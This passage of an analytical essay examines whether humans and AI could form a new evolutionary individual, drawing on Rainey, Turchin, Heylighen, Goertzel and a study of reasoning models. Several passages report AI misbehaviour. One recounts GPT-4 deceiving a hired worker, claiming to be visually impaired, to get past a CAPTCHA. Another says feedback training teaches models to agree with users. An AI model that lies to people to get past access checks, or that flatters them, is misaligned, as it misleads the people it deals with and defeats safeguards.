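The red cells survived because the experimenters were selecting for yellow. If they had selected for fast growth instead, they would have helped to eliminate the red cells. Selection on a whole protects only the parts that contribute to whatever makes the whole successful. Likewise, when markets select firms for profit, they protect only the people who contribute to that profit.

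Rainey imagines a law as the scaffold that would give people and AI the joint inheritance they now lack. It would require everyone to have a personal AI device and parents to copy the contents of their devices onto their children's. A child would then inherit its parents' genes and an AI system shaped by years of interaction with them. Families would differ in both, and some combinations would leave more descendants than others.

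At first only the device would depend on its partner, but Rainey expects selection to make the dependence mutual. Eventually the device and the person might stay together without the law, as communities in theoretical models evolved ways to keep their mixture stable after the scaffold was gone. If so, people could easily end the arrangement only before they came to need it.

Rainey calls such transitions "imminently realizable". A government could pass the law quickly, but selection would take much longer. The bacterial communities went through 35 rounds in 70 days. At 25 years per human generation, 35 rounds would take 875 years, and AI developers would have replaced the underlying systems many times by then.

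Those replacements would also weaken inheritance. If a few companies supplied every family with the same new model each year, the families' devices would differ only in the personal data they had inherited. Rainey doubts that the information passed on could ever be free from outside influence. He raises this mainly as a political danger, because a state or a religious group could use the devices to steer behaviour. It is also a problem for the evolutionary argument, because parents do not pass on a trait that outsiders keep rewriting.

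Rainey also considers the objection that AI is a tool like any other, and that people and hammers have long shaped each other without becoming a single organism. He replies that AI, unlike a hammer, can learn from its user and respond at once, so dependence on it could grow far more quickly. That is a good reason to expect faster change, but speed alone doesn't make people and AI reproduce together.

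### Three routes

In 2025 Rainey and another evolutionary biologist, Michael Hochberg, published a broader version of the idea in the journal *PNAS*, using the union that produced complex cells as their model. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), they suggested that people could provide reproduction and energy, while AI served as the centre for information. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) adds that people might become subcomponents of an entity that AI coordinates. Hochberg called such a change "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", because many earlier transitions involved a loss of autonomy and led to more complex and stable organisation.

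A stable system doesn't necessarily benefit its parts. A stable cell may be a success for the lineage of cells, but that doesn't mean the bacterium gained by joining. People care about their own lives as well as the stability of the system they belong to.

The cell is also an imperfect model because its two founders were already separate lineages, whereas people made AI. Rainey addresses this difference in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026). In an *autogenic* transition, a lineage produces a new component from within itself and later reproduces together with it. He points out that most things a lineage produces, such as duplicated genes, tools and languages, change its evolution without creating a new individual. Others become independent lineages, such as certain cancers in dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish that began as an animal's own cells and now spread from one animal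 to another. What a lineage produces therefore may not remain part of it or continue to serve it.

Rainey distinguishes three routes by which AI might become part of a new individual.

On the first route, AI is a lasting infrastructure that does not reproduce. Developers retrain and update it, so it retains improvements, and people's success in life comes to depend on how well they fit in with it. Someone an AI system recommends for jobs and introduces to possible partners may have more children than someone it does not. AI would then influence human evolution, but unions of people and AI would not produce offspring unions that selection could act on. Rainey accepts that this route largely fails to meet the conditions for a new individual, although the 2025 article took a system of this kind as its main case.

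On the second route, AI systems reproduce and evolve as separate lineages, then form partnerships with people. Such partners can have conflicting interests, so they would need sanctions or other restraints like those between legumes and their root bacteria.

The third route is the law about inherited devices, or a custom with the same effect. Rainey considers this the clearest candidate for an autogenic transition because each child would inherit the whole combination. The second route, which brings in an independent partner, could lead to the same result as the third, which makes a tool hereditary.

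All of this is conditional. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, the introduction to the journal issue that contained the 2023 article, places Rainey's proposal in a line of enquiry it describes as more speculative than the others. The Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) states that his latest article does not predict a transition.

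### Firms that copy themselves

Rainey's example of firms is closer to current practice than a law about children's devices. Firms differ and compete, but they don't usually reproduce. Rainey suggests AI could change this if it stored a firm's routines, knowledge, training methods and ways of making decisions. Someone could then copy the system to a new place, where it would recruit new people and form a firm that resembled the old one.

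Suppose an insurance firm keeps all its procedures and past decisions in an AI system. To open an office in another city, it copies the system and hires 40 local people, and the system trains them. The two offices handle claims the same way, though they share no staff. A fast-food chain does something similar with a manual, which contains far less of what experienced staff know.

Suppose there are two kinds of office, one where staff often overrule the AI and another where they rarely do, which is more profitable. In each round of expansion, every office of the first kind opens one more like itself and every office of the second kind opens two. Starting with one of each, there are 2⁵ = 32 of the first kind and 3⁵ = 243 of the second after five rounds. About 88% of offices now have staff who rarely overrule the AI, even if nobody set out to make staff obedient. Rainey expects a similar result,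 with firms choosing, training and keeping people to the extent that they comply with routines that AI manages.

He then makes a comparison with the cell. The archaeon gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the whole cell, and the bacterium became the mitochondrion, which provides energy under the nucleus's control. Evolutionary theory does not guarantee that the lineage that starts a transition will end up in charge. People could therefore end up in an "essential but subordinate" role even though they invented AI.

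The argument for "subordinate" is fairly strong. Selection among firms favours whatever helps firms spread and gives no extra weight to the part that came first. Know-how moving from staff into software also resembles genes moving from the mitochondrion into the nucleus, since in both cases the whole can keep using an ability after the part that first had it has lost it.

Rainey also argues that the parts lost autonomy in every known transition. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because losing independent reproduction is part of the definition of such a transition and doesn't show how much say people would have over their work or government.

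The argument for "essential" is weaker still for firms. When a cell divides, each daughter cell receives mitochondria from its parent, which it cannot make from scratch or find outside. The insurance firm's new office receives only the AI system from its parent. Its staff come from the local labour market, and their children don't have to work for the firm. The office is more like a young squid, which must pick up its luminous bacteria from the sea. To resemble a cell, the firm would have to staff its new offices with the children of existing employees and have no other source of workers.

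The staff are therefore needed only if the office works better with them. Suppose a third version of the office had no staff, and each such office opened three more in each round. After five rounds there would be 4⁵ = 1,024 of them, 79% of all the offices, and inheritance would work just as well. If customers distrusted offices without staff, those offices might spread slowly and the staffed ones might outnumber them. Rainey's mechanism is compatible with either result.

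Schönfeldt develops the same example in *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*. In a 2026 article, Rainey thanks Schönfeldt, a researcher at the University of Vienna, for ideas about how the structure of businesses might suit them to evolve as wholes. Schönfeldt argues that most organisations do not reproduce regularly because training people and transferring a structure take so many resources. AI agents that learn from their human colleagues and can be copied would greatly reduce the resources needed. Organisations made up of people and these agents could then form lines of descent, and those that failed to acquire enough resources would leave no offspring.

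Schönfeldt describes these results as preliminary, and they do not settle whether people would stay. He writes, "Where humans are needed, new employees can be hired and trained", which leaves open how often they will be needed. Schönfeldt also argues that mixed organisations may become more intelligent than organisations with only human staff. That is a reason to bring AI in, but to show that people would remain, he would have to compare mixed organisations with ones that consist only of AI.

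People look more secure on Rainey's third route, because the union reproduces through the birth of children. But this is partly a matter of definition, since a union without people would no longer count as one. Oxymonads lost the mitochondria their ancestors had, and the lineage survives. AI could likewise survive the end of its union with people if AI systems could maintain and copy themselves.

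Employees have an advantage over mitochondria because they can leave. An employee who resigns can work elsewhere and vote for laws that restrict the firm, while a mitochondrion soon stops working outside its cell. Rainey's firms would therefore subordinate people less completely than a cell subordinates its mitochondria, as long as people had some other way to make a living, but would also give them less assurance of being needed.

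### Evolving together and thinking together

A union of people and AI could reproduce as a unit without thinking as one, just as a plant evolves as a single individual though its cells do not share thoughts. In *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, Shi (2026) proposes that for such a union to be a *cognitive* individual, its human and artificial parts must also jointly maintain, use and revise representations of events over time.

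This requires more than dependence. A driver may depend on a navigation system to find the way, but the system is still an external aid. Shi sets out five levels of integration, which need not occur in order.

| Level | Illustration | Shi's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental use | A tourist has AI translate a menu | Current tools |
| Cognitive scaffolding | AI organises a student's notes, and the student decides what matters | Common today |
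| Recurrent functional coupling | A programmer and an AI assistant develop a lasting routine in which each responds to the other | Emerging |
| Partial informational integration | A clinic and its AI build up a shared record that affects later decisions by both | Possible in AI agents and workflows |
| Constitutive cognitive integration | A person and an AI jointly hold memories, and either can revise them for use in many parts of life | Not established |

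Shi's proposal is testable. Evidence for the fifth level would include a person's recollection changing the AI's record, and that record measurably changing what the person later remembers or infers. The shared content would also have to carry over between different kinds of task, such as from conversation to planning. Shi accepts that current AI systems can store records of past events and use them to guide behaviour. But nobody has demonstrated that a person and an AI system share one continuous history in this way.

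The lower levels can still affect people a great deal. If an AI system wrongly records that a patient is allergic to penicillin, doctors relying on the record may avoid the drug for years, and each decision to avoid it may make the error seem more credible. Shi recommends that designers separate stored records, the inferences AI draws from them, and the authority to act on them, so that people can inspect and correct each one.

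Shi's strongest level also requires that errors be corrected in ways that preserve human authorship and control. People in the position Rainey describes, essential but subordinate, would not have that control. A union of people and AI could therefore meet Rainey's conditions for a new evolutionary individual and still fail Shi's test for a cognitive one, because the people in it could no longer correct the system they depended on.

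## The growth of human societies from bands to states

People organized themselves into larger systems long before AI could be part of them. The largest *polity*, or independent political unit, had a few hundred members 15,000 years ago and has more than a billion today. Human beings did most of the work throughout, with help from animals and later machines, so this history shows how people fared as parts of a growing system.

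Carmel (2023), in *Human societal development*, traced the size of the largest societies and the number of occupations in them.

| Period | Society | People | Occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 15,000 years ago | A tribe made up of forager bands | Hundreds | 2–4 |
| About 8,600 years ago | Çatalhöyük, a town in Anatolia | At least 3,500 | No sign of an increase |
| 5,800–5,100 years ago | Uruk, a city-state in Mesopotamia | About 90,000, with its hinterland | More than 10 |
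| From 5,100 years ago | United Egypt | About 0.9 million at first | More than 60 by 3,900 years ago |
| About 2,000 years ago | Roman Empire | Tens of millions | Several hundred |
| Since 1982 | China | More than a billion | Thousands in modern states |

Anthropologists often sort societies into bands, tribes, chiefdoms and states, a scheme Elman Service proposed in 1962. *Scaling human sociopolitical complexity* notes that critics have always objected to fitting so much variety into four classes, though others still find the scheme useful.

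### Competition between societies

Peter Turchin, the son of Valentin Turchin, studies history with mathematical models and large datasets. *The Great Holocene Transformation* (Turchin, 2025) argues that competition between societies, especially war, made them larger and more cooperative over the last 10,000 years, whereas his father attributed larger wholes to new levels of control. Peter Turchin calls this competitive process *cultural multilevel selection*. He thinks it produced oppression and inequality as well as institutions that improve welfare.

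"Multilevel" refers to pressures that act in opposite directions at different levels. In *Multilevel Selection II*, Peter Turchin gives the example of provincial rulers who want to leave a kingdom and keep their taxes. Suppose a kingdom has ten dukes, who each collect 100 in taxes and pass 40 to the king. A duke who secedes keeps all 100, so every duke has a reason to leave. If they all leave, each has at most 100 to spend on defence, while the king of a similar kingdom next door still receives 400 and can conquer the duchies one at a time. Polities grow when the danger from outside outweighs the temptation to secede, and break up when it doesn't.

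Human societies mostly grow by combining smaller polities. The Romans divided Gaul into about 300 districts that followed the territories of its tribes, and grouped these into about 60 larger units that followed tribal confederations. When the Carolingian empire collapsed in the ninth century, it split into kingdoms, then duchies, then counties, and the Capetian kings had to rebuild France castle by castle. Auvergne still bears the name of a confederation that Julius Caesar conquered. Unlike cells, which seldom survive the death of the body, these districts outlasted several of the states that contained them.

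Competition can favour cooperative societies only if societies differ. In *Selection of Organization at the Social Level*, Heylighen and Campbell (1995) attribute these differences to people's tendency to adopt the majority view. Suppose 60% of adults in one village, but only 40% in another, think neighbours should share food in a famine. Most children in the first village will grow up in favour of sharing and most in the second against it, until each village is almost unanimous. If sharing helps a village survive, the custom can then spread as villages that share replace or absorb those that don't.

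### What the historical data show

Peter Turchin and his colleagues test the theory with Seshat: Global History Databank, a database of past societies. *The two types of society* describes a version of it with more than 400 polities from 30 locations around the world. The database covers social structure, technology, information systems, economies and ways of getting food. Researchers have used 51 of its variables to measure social complexity. Turchin's book draws on data from about 800 societies.

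In one Seshat study, many indicators of complexity reduced to a single dimension, so a polity's score on one indicator is a good guide to its scores on the others. *The two types of society* largely replicated the earlier findings with a different statistical method.

In *Tempo and Mode in Cultural Macroevolution*, Turchin and Gavrilets (2021) review the Seshat results and find long periods of apparent stability broken by rapid change. They conclude that the most important influence on large-scale change was interaction between polities, including war, competition, exchange and selective imitation. Imitation makes selection less brutal than the word suggests, because a kingdom can gain the advantage of its rival's tax system by copying it, without being conquered.

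*Rise of the war machines* examined what predicted changes in military technology over almost 10,000 years. World population, connections between regions, ironworking and horse riding were strong predictors, while a polity's own population, territory and quality of government played no major role. This removes one objection to Peter Turchin's account, that large states might have developed better weapons because they were large, but it doesn't show that better weapons made societies larger.

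Most of the quantitative evidence comes from one source, the Seshat database. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of research in Peter Turchin's field, counts eight quantitative works on the evolution of social complexity, six of which use Seshat. New statistical methods can correct faulty analyses of these data but not any errors in the data themselves, such as a wrong population figure for a Bronze Age kingdom.

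Societies also shrink, but *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions* reports that increases in complexity appear more common than decreases, and takes this as consistent with a force that pushes societies towards greater complexity. But increases also outnumber decreases in Szathmáry's random walk above a minimum, which involves no such force. The finding is evidence of a force only if increases also outnumber decreases among societies well above the minimum.

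Some critics doubt that selection between groups is needed to explain human cooperation. Krasnow (2016), in *Ultrasociality without group selection*, argues that much of the psychology behind cooperation is older than farming and did not come from group selection. The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks that favouring relatives and returning favours explain a great deal of human altruism. Peter Turchin, in *The ‘Big Mistake’ and ‘Grand Deception’ Hypotheses*, replies that neither can explain cooperation in huge groups of unrelated people. Both sides may be partly right. An ancient psychology could have made cooperation possible, while competition between societies spread the armies, taxes and laws that extended it to millions of strangers.

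### Farming and the cost of agreement

*Playing the political game* presents a model in which groups grow because their members benefit from cooperating, but agreeing on rules takes more effort as they grow. If every pair of members has to agree, a group of 10 needs 45 agreements and a group of 100 needs 4,950. With a leader who settles matters with each of the others, the group of 100 needs only 99. Growing groups therefore adopt hierarchy. Farming, the main rival explanation, speeds up the process because it settles people in one place and packs them closer together.

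This explanation is compatible with Peter Turchin's. Farming could produce large, densely populated societies, and war could decide which of them spread. *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution* notes that productive farming, large groups, cities, political hierarchy and unequal wealth often occur together, which makes it hard to tell whether any one of them caused the others.

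A laboratory experiment that Heylighen and Campbell describe also supports the idea that a coordinator helps a group. Groups of five people each received a few playing cards and had to find the best poker hand they could make together. Some groups could use all ten links between members, some formed a circle, and some had one person in the middle with links to the other four. Groups with a person in the middle did best, even when that person was the least able of the five. Groups with all ten links gradually stopped using many of them and moved towards having one person in the middle.

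Heylighen and Campbell warn that the task may not be typical. But if the result holds more widely, a group can depend heavily on having a coordinator even though it matters very little who fills the role. Nothing in the experiment suggests that the coordinator must be human.

### New media and new sources of energy

In *Human Metasystem Transition (HMST) Theory*, Cadell Last (2015) applies Valentin Turchin's theory to human history. He argues that each large increase in the scale of human organisation combined a new information medium with a new source of energy.

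| Organisation | Medium | Energy | Size | Time the change took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bands and tribes | Spoken language | Hunted and cooked meat | Usually 100–250 people | Hundreds of thousands of years or more |
| Chiefdoms and kingdoms | Writing | Farming | 1,000 to 100 million | Thousands of years |
| Nation-states | Printing | Fossil fuels | Up to 1.5 billion | Centuries |
| Global system (forecast) | Internet | Mainly solar power | 8–12 billion | Possibly complete this century |

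A communication medium allows people to organise the energy supply, and the energy supports more people who can use the medium. Printing, for example, spread the technical knowledge people needed to exploit coal and oil. The wealth from those fuels allowed more people to read and add to that knowledge.

Last claims that the new medium always came before the new energy source became stable. The claim depends on the word "stable", because farming began thousands of years before writing. The Inca Empire, one of Last's examples of a large agricultural state, kept its records on knotted cords and had no writing in the usual sense. East Asia had movable type centuries before Europe, but Last accepts that printing changed Europe far more. Three past transitions, with exceptions like these, are a weak basis for predicting a fourth.

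Last is cautious about the forecast. He doesn't know whether the next system would be a world government, closer cooperation between states, stronger local government or a new kind of control that uses AI and collective intelligence. His figure of 8 to 12 billion is the number of people the system might connect, not a measure of the work it would need from them.

Peter Turchin's theory gives little support to this last step. Competition can favour larger states because there are other states to compete with, but a society that covered the whole world would have no rivals. Heylighen and Campbell make the same point against Valentin Turchin's forecast of world government. They also observe that the threat of an outside enemy is one of the main reasons people cooperate within a group, and a world society would face no such threat.

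### Why societies need restraint

Heylighen and Campbell think human societies are much less integrated than bodies or ant colonies because people who cooperate still compete to reproduce. A worker ant normally cannot have offspring, so its genes spread only if the colony does well. A soldier who dies defending a city protects everyone in it, including those who hid during the battle and may later have more children. People therefore have reasons both to serve the group and to let others make the sacrifices.

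Four kinds of restraint keep this conflict within limits.

| Restraint | How it works | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual monitoring | Neighbours and colleagues notice cheating and punish it | In groups too large for everyone to know one another |
| Internalised restraint | People obey moral or religious rules even when nobody is watching | In mixed societies where beliefs differ |
| Law | Specialists enforce written rules | Where enforcement costs too much or people find loopholes |
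| Markets | Competition stops a seller from demanding too much | In booms and crashes, and wherever nothing else prevents fraud |

A large society seems to need all four, although they can conflict. For example, a shopkeeper's religion may require closing on a holy day when the law allows trade and competitors stay open. Heylighen and Campbell conclude that it is hard to see any integrated controller in such a mixture. Their position is between Valentin Turchin's picture of society as a super-organism and the view that there is no control above the individual.

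A society with human components must support police, judges and inspectors, who enforce these restraints but produce no food or tools. Copies of one AI model might need fewer restraints, because no copy gains by having more offspring than the others, and that would strengthen the efficiency objection. But identical copies can share the same fault, and agents that work for rival firms would still have conflicting aims.

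Loose integration also gives people some protection. Heylighen and Campbell complain that factory workers often cover for colleagues who do poor work, which lowers output. The same loyalty helps workers resist managers who demand too much, whereas cells have no comparable way to resist the body they belong to.

People at the top have more opportunities to use the system for their own benefit. A coordinator can be so valuable that the group still gains after the coordinator takes a large share. Heylighen and Campbell cite special shops for senior Soviet officials and American chief executives who reportedly earned about 200 times as much as their lowest-paid workers. Soviet factories also needed their workers, but being needed did not give the workers access to the special shops.

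### Is a society an individual?

Carmel thinks human societies may be turning into individuals in the evolutionary sense, as groups of cells once did. His three criteria are size, specialisation and *inseparability*, which means that members cannot survive and reproduce apart from the society. A few foragers could leave their band and start another, because they had most of the skills they needed. Since the first cities, hardly any small group has had all the skills its members depend on.

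Specialisation can make a small part of society very important. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* describes a model in which specialised guilds let a population keep more skills but make it more likely to lose some if it shrinks. For example, if only three families know how to make glass, one epidemic could end glassmaking.

Carmel goes further and argues that when separation is impossible, an individual's fate depends completely on their society's. This doesn't follow, because people can depend on society in general without depending on the one they live in. A Roman potter could not have lived alone but might have worked just as well in Persia, and many people leave failing states or live through their collapse.

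Human societies also lack reproductive specialisation. In bodies and insect colonies, some members stopped reproducing while the group still numbered only hundreds. Human societies have reached a billion members without anything similar. Carmel argues that societies evolve through changes in behaviour, so no class of people has to stop reproducing.

In *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, Nejad Kourki (2025) objects that this abandons the explanatory part of the theory. Like Rainey, Nejad Kourki requires wholes to reproduce, because many offspring provide many variations to select from. Other kinds of selection achieve much less. A stand of aspens can outcompete its neighbours by growing faster, and a microbe can outlast its competitors by lying dormant. Societies mostly succeed in these two ways.

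Some defenders of the idea have tried to avoid this objection by changing what they count as an individual. Davison and Michod propose that groups of cultural traditions, such as the toolmaking, hunting and butchery that together make up big-game hunting, became the new individuals. Nejad Kourki replies that traditions are more like traits than individuals. Davison and Michod's proposal would also make people easier to replace, because a tradition does not necessarily need people to carry it on. A machine that learned to hunt and taught other machines would continue the tradition.

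McShea (2023), in *Four reasons for scepticism about a human major transition in social individuality*, compares people in societies with cells in bodies. A cell belongs to one body, but a nurse may belong to a hospital, a union, a church and a country that make different demands. A baker can retrain as a bus driver, while most specialised cells cannot change type. McShea also finds little evidence that people have become simpler as members of societies, the way mitochondria did inside cells.

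On this evidence, human societies are not individuals in the way bodies are. People have kept abilities their jobs don't use, so they can change jobs and societies more easily than a cell can change bodies.

Carmel predicts that as societies become more complex, they will control people more and also provide more care. Nejad Kourki cites the anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow, who argue that some of the earliest cities in Mesopotamia, the Indus Valley and Ukraine had much less control from above than later states. If they are right, a society can grow without taking a fixed amount of freedom from each member.

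### More people, and more work outside their heads

Societies grew partly by adding people and partly by moving memory and coordination into records and offices that outlasted any one person. A village steward could remember who owed grain, but nobody could do so for the 40,000 people of Uruk. The first written records are largely lists for administration and taxes. Offices with set duties let a new steward replace an old one, and machines later took over much of the physical work.

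Each of these changes eliminated some of the work that people had done, yet the number of occupations rose from a handful to thousands. This is the best historical evidence that new tools complement people. Until recently, however, every tool still required people to do something, such as read the tablet, write the book or tend the steam engine. An AI agent can read a record, decide what it requires and act on it, so the past increase in occupations is weaker evidence about AI than about earlier tools.

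Carmel's measure of size also counts people, so a society cannot grow by that measure without adding them. If a country replaced half its population with machines and doubled its output, it would count as smaller. McShea instead describes success through growth as success in competing for resources, especially energy. By that standard, a country could grow while its population fell.

Industrialisation had already made population a poorer guide to power. Last notes that fossil fuels gave European states an enormous advantage over other peoples, and Britain ruled India although India had several times its population. Britain still needed soldiers, miners and clerks. No state in the historical record could do without such people, so competition between states never tested whether a state could succeed with hardly any of them. Every successful state relied on them, which shows that they were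 essential with the substitutes then available, but not that they will be once machines can fill the same roles.

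## The global brain and mixed societies of people and AI agents

Some writers expect people to keep a lasting place in a system that would cover the planet and include AI. According to the *global brain* hypothesis, people, computers and the links between them form a single distributed intelligence, or soon will. In 1938, H. G. Wells described a forerunner, a store of all human knowledge that anyone could consult, with copies around the world. Later versions of the idea start from the internet.

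Francis Heylighen, a colleague of Valentin Turchin, is one of the main theorists of the global brain. In his historical review *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, he analyses how selfish individuals could organise themselves into a more intelligent system with the help of an advanced form of the Web. Traffic maps work a little like this. Drivers let their phones report their speed in order to get directions, and the combined reports produce a live map that no driver could make alone.

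### Heylighen's reply to Chalmers

The philosopher David Chalmers examined a forecast in which people are needed only for the first step. If people can build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines, that machine can design a better one, and so on, until the latest machine far surpasses human intelligence.

In *A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), Heylighen replied that intelligence depends on rich interaction with the world, so a program sealed inside a computer can't acquire it. An intelligent system also needs values to choose between actions, and he thought values come from evolution and experience. A machine with a body might acquire both, but artificial bodies are very hard to build. Heylighen concluded that superhuman intelligence could arise only in a network that includes people, who already have bodies and values.

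He was writing when most programs waited for input and robots were at about the level of insects. AI agents no longer fit that description. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) describes agents that stay active on a computer, make copies of themselves, give each copy part of a task and combine the results. An agent that writes a program, runs it and reads the error message is interacting with something outside itself. It lacks the range of sensations a body provides, but human programmers learn from error messages too.

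A weaker version of the premise about interaction still holds. Evans and colleagues point out that language models learn from the accumulated products of human social life. People have burned themselves on hot pans and written about it, so a model can explain that a hot pan burns. Human experience was therefore essential to making these systems, but they may not always need more of it.

The premise about values has held up better, though it supports a weaker conclusion than Heylighen wanted. Developers now give models something like values through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated kinds of answers more likely. The ratings bring human experience into the model, but imperfectly. The philosopher Susan Schneider notes in *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (2026) that users tend to prefer answers that match what they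 already believe, so models learn to agree with them.

People could supply a system's values at the start without remaining part of it, just as a charity can follow its founder's instructions for a century after the founder's death. Heylighen could answer that instructions go out of date, so people have to keep reporting how their lives are going. That is a good answer if the system exists to serve people, but a system built to maximise a company's profit needs to know how people feel only when their feelings affect sales. The premise therefore gives people a lasting place provided that somebody gives the system the purpose of serving people and the system keeps that purpose.

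Robots have improved more slowly than software, but they are well past the level of insects. For example, driverless taxis carry paying passengers through city traffic. Robots still seem much less adaptable than a plumber in an unfamiliar house, so people keep an advantage in some physical work. Heylighen's premise that artificial bodies are hard to build is weaker than the assumption in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* that machines can never do some essential physical task.

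An AI system can also act through people. Schneider recounts that GPT-4 hired a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that keeps programs out of websites, by claiming to be visually impaired. The person was essential for that task because the website's designers had reserved it for human beings. However, the person didn't control the larger plan and had been misled about who the employer was. If a global brain used people in this way, they would keep the work only until robots became cheaper.

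Heylighen's premises count against a superintelligence that has no contact with the world, but not against a network of AI agents, cameras, laboratories and robots, which would have plenty of contact. To show that the network must include people, he would also need the premise that only people can supply the contact or the values, which evidence from 2025 and 2026 has made harder to defend.

### The return to Eden

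In *Return to Eden*, Heylighen (2013) expected the global brain to be an intelligence distributed across all people and artifacts, with practical versions of four divine attributes. It would have all the knowledge needed to solve our problems, be available everywhere, provide any product or service at negligible cost, and aim at the greatest happiness for the greatest number. He thought this likely within a few decades. The global brain would also support and challenge individuals to develop their abilities and create new knowledge.

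The forecast about cost is hard to reconcile with his view that the network needs people. If the network can provide any service at negligible cost, that presumably includes diagnosis, teaching and research, and it could hardly do so while paying millions of doctors, teachers and scientists. People might work for nothing because they enjoyed it, but their contribution would then be welcome rather than essential, like that of an amateur gardener in a town full of cheap vegetables.

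The fourth attribute gives people a more secure place, because a system that aims at human happiness has no reason to discard them. Heylighen still sees dangers in the transition, including failures that spread through a tightly connected network, false ideas that spread like parasites, a backlash against rapid change, and the loss of human abilities through a passive life. He proposes precautions such as a "global immune system". The loss of abilities bears directly on replacement. If people stop practising medicine because the network does it well, they will no longer be able to take over when the network fails, and they will be less able to judge whether it still serves them.

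### Joining the machine

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who runs the AI company SingularityNET, has defended the idea of a global brain since the 1990s but gives people a less stable role in it. In *The Emergence of Global Web Intelligence*, he expected two phases. First, a mind separate from people would form on the Web, and people would interact with it through their computers. Later, it would draw in most or all people and become a collective human and digital entity.

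He expected a mind on the Web because of its computing power. Suppose somebody in 1996 starts building a supercomputer out of 100,000 of the best chips and takes three years. If chips double in speed every 18 months, a new chip in 1999 is four times as fast, so the finished machine is only as powerful as 25,000 new chips. After three more years, it matches little more than 6,000. The Web avoids this problem because the owners of its parts replace them continually without rebuilding the whole.

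AI developers have since built very large machines in data centres anyway, so intelligence did not have to wait for the whole Web. The argument for a network, that anyone can swap an old part for a better one, also implies a risk for people. Human brains don't double in speed every 18 months, so people could be among the parts that get replaced.

Goertzel has accepted something close to this conclusion. In *Creating Internet Intelligence*, he forecasts another metasystem transition, which would join people and machines in a "human–digital" global brain and lead to "the obsolescence of the human race as we know it". He has since argued that a machine takeover looks different if people gradually become the machines, which he thinks could feel like growing into a new kind of humanity rather than being defeated by something alien.

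How a change feels doesn't settle whether people survive it. Someone might add a memory chip at 40, hand most of their planning to software at 60, and consist almost entirely of software at 80. If the software is still the same person, a human being has joined the global brain; otherwise, the system has replaced a human being so slowly that nobody objected. Engineers could carry out every step without knowing which had happened.

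The structures Goertzel proposes don't need human members either. His *mindplex* is a group of minds that keep their own goals but can share thoughts directly, and can even fuse and separate again. *Mindplexes, Non-Ordinary Consciousness, and Artificial General Intelligence* defines its members as "humans and/or AI's", so a mindplex could consist only of AI. *General Artificial Intelligence and the Global Brain* (2013), published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, includes his suggestion that an AGI could give the global brain a conscious centre and more explicit goals. It might eventually act as a "global AI nanny" that helps society monitor its own behaviour. People would have a place in this system because its purpose would be to care for them, but they would have very little control over it.

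*The human brain's edge is fading* (Acuna, 2026) reports Goertzel's view that people are still better than AI at imaginative leaps into the unknown, but that AI will surpass them at high-level strategy by about 2028. Valentin Turchin based the human role on creativity and hoped its boundary would keep moving. On Goertzel's forecast, machines would cross an important part of that boundary.

### Intelligence as a social product

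Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, who work with a Google research team, do not expect a single global mind. They argue that each earlier leap in intelligence produced a larger group that could think together, without much improvement in individual brains. Primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups. Language let knowledge accumulate across generations. Writing, law and bureaucracy then moved some of this intelligence into institutions, so a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts could help run an economy without understanding it.

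Evans and colleagues expect AI to continue this sequence through "centaurs", combinations of people and AI. One person might direct many agents in the morning and share a single AI system with hundreds of colleagues in the afternoon. Whether such a combination does better than AI alone depends on the task. Evans and colleagues think the next leap will come from eight billion people interacting with hundreds of billions, and eventually trillions, of agents.

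They argue that intelligence is social even within one machine, and cite an experiment on reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) gave six models 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other areas. Two were reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and four were ordinary models trained to follow instructions. Another AI model then searched the written steps for signs of conversation, such as a question followed by an answer, a change of viewpoint, a clash between views or an attempt to reconcile them.

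The reasoning models' text was much more like a conversation. Questions with answers appeared 34.5 percentage points more often in DeepSeek-R1's text than in text from DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model built on the same base. Changes of viewpoint were 21 points more common and attempts at reconciliation 19 points more common. The comparison took into account that the reasoning models' text was longer. In one chemistry problem, the AI judge distinguished five voices in DeepSeek-R1's text, including a sceptical one that kept re-examining assumptions. DeepSeek-V3 worked through the same problem without disagreement and gave a wrong answer.

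This could have been a difference in style, so Kim and colleagues altered the internal activity of a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1. They used a tool that separates this activity into thousands of features, one of which responds to words such as "Oh!" when they express surprise in a conversation. They tested the model on 1,024 puzzles that involve reaching a target number by arithmetic, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8% when they strengthened the feature, and fell to 23.8% when they pushed it in the opposite direction.

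Strengthening the feature also made the model check its results and break problems into parts more often. The researchers estimate that these strategies account for about a fifth of the gain. The rest seems to come more directly from the conversational pattern, but this evidence comes from one feature in one small model, so it gives only limited support for a general claim.

Kim and colleagues also tested whether models develop these habits without instruction. They trained a model with three billion parameters on the arithmetic puzzle, giving 90% of the reward for a correct answer, 10% for the right format and nothing for debate. Over 250 training steps, accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%, and questions and clashes between views became more frequent. By step 120, the model's text read like two characters with different approaches who called themselves "we".

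They also first trained some models on worked solutions written as dialogue and others on solutions to the same problems written in a single voice, then trained both groups on the puzzle. The models trained on dialogue learned faster.

| Model and stage of training | Accuracy after dialogue | Accuracy after a single voice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B, step 40 | about 38% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, step 70 | 11% | 5% |
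| Llama-3.2-3B, step 150 | 40% | about 18% |

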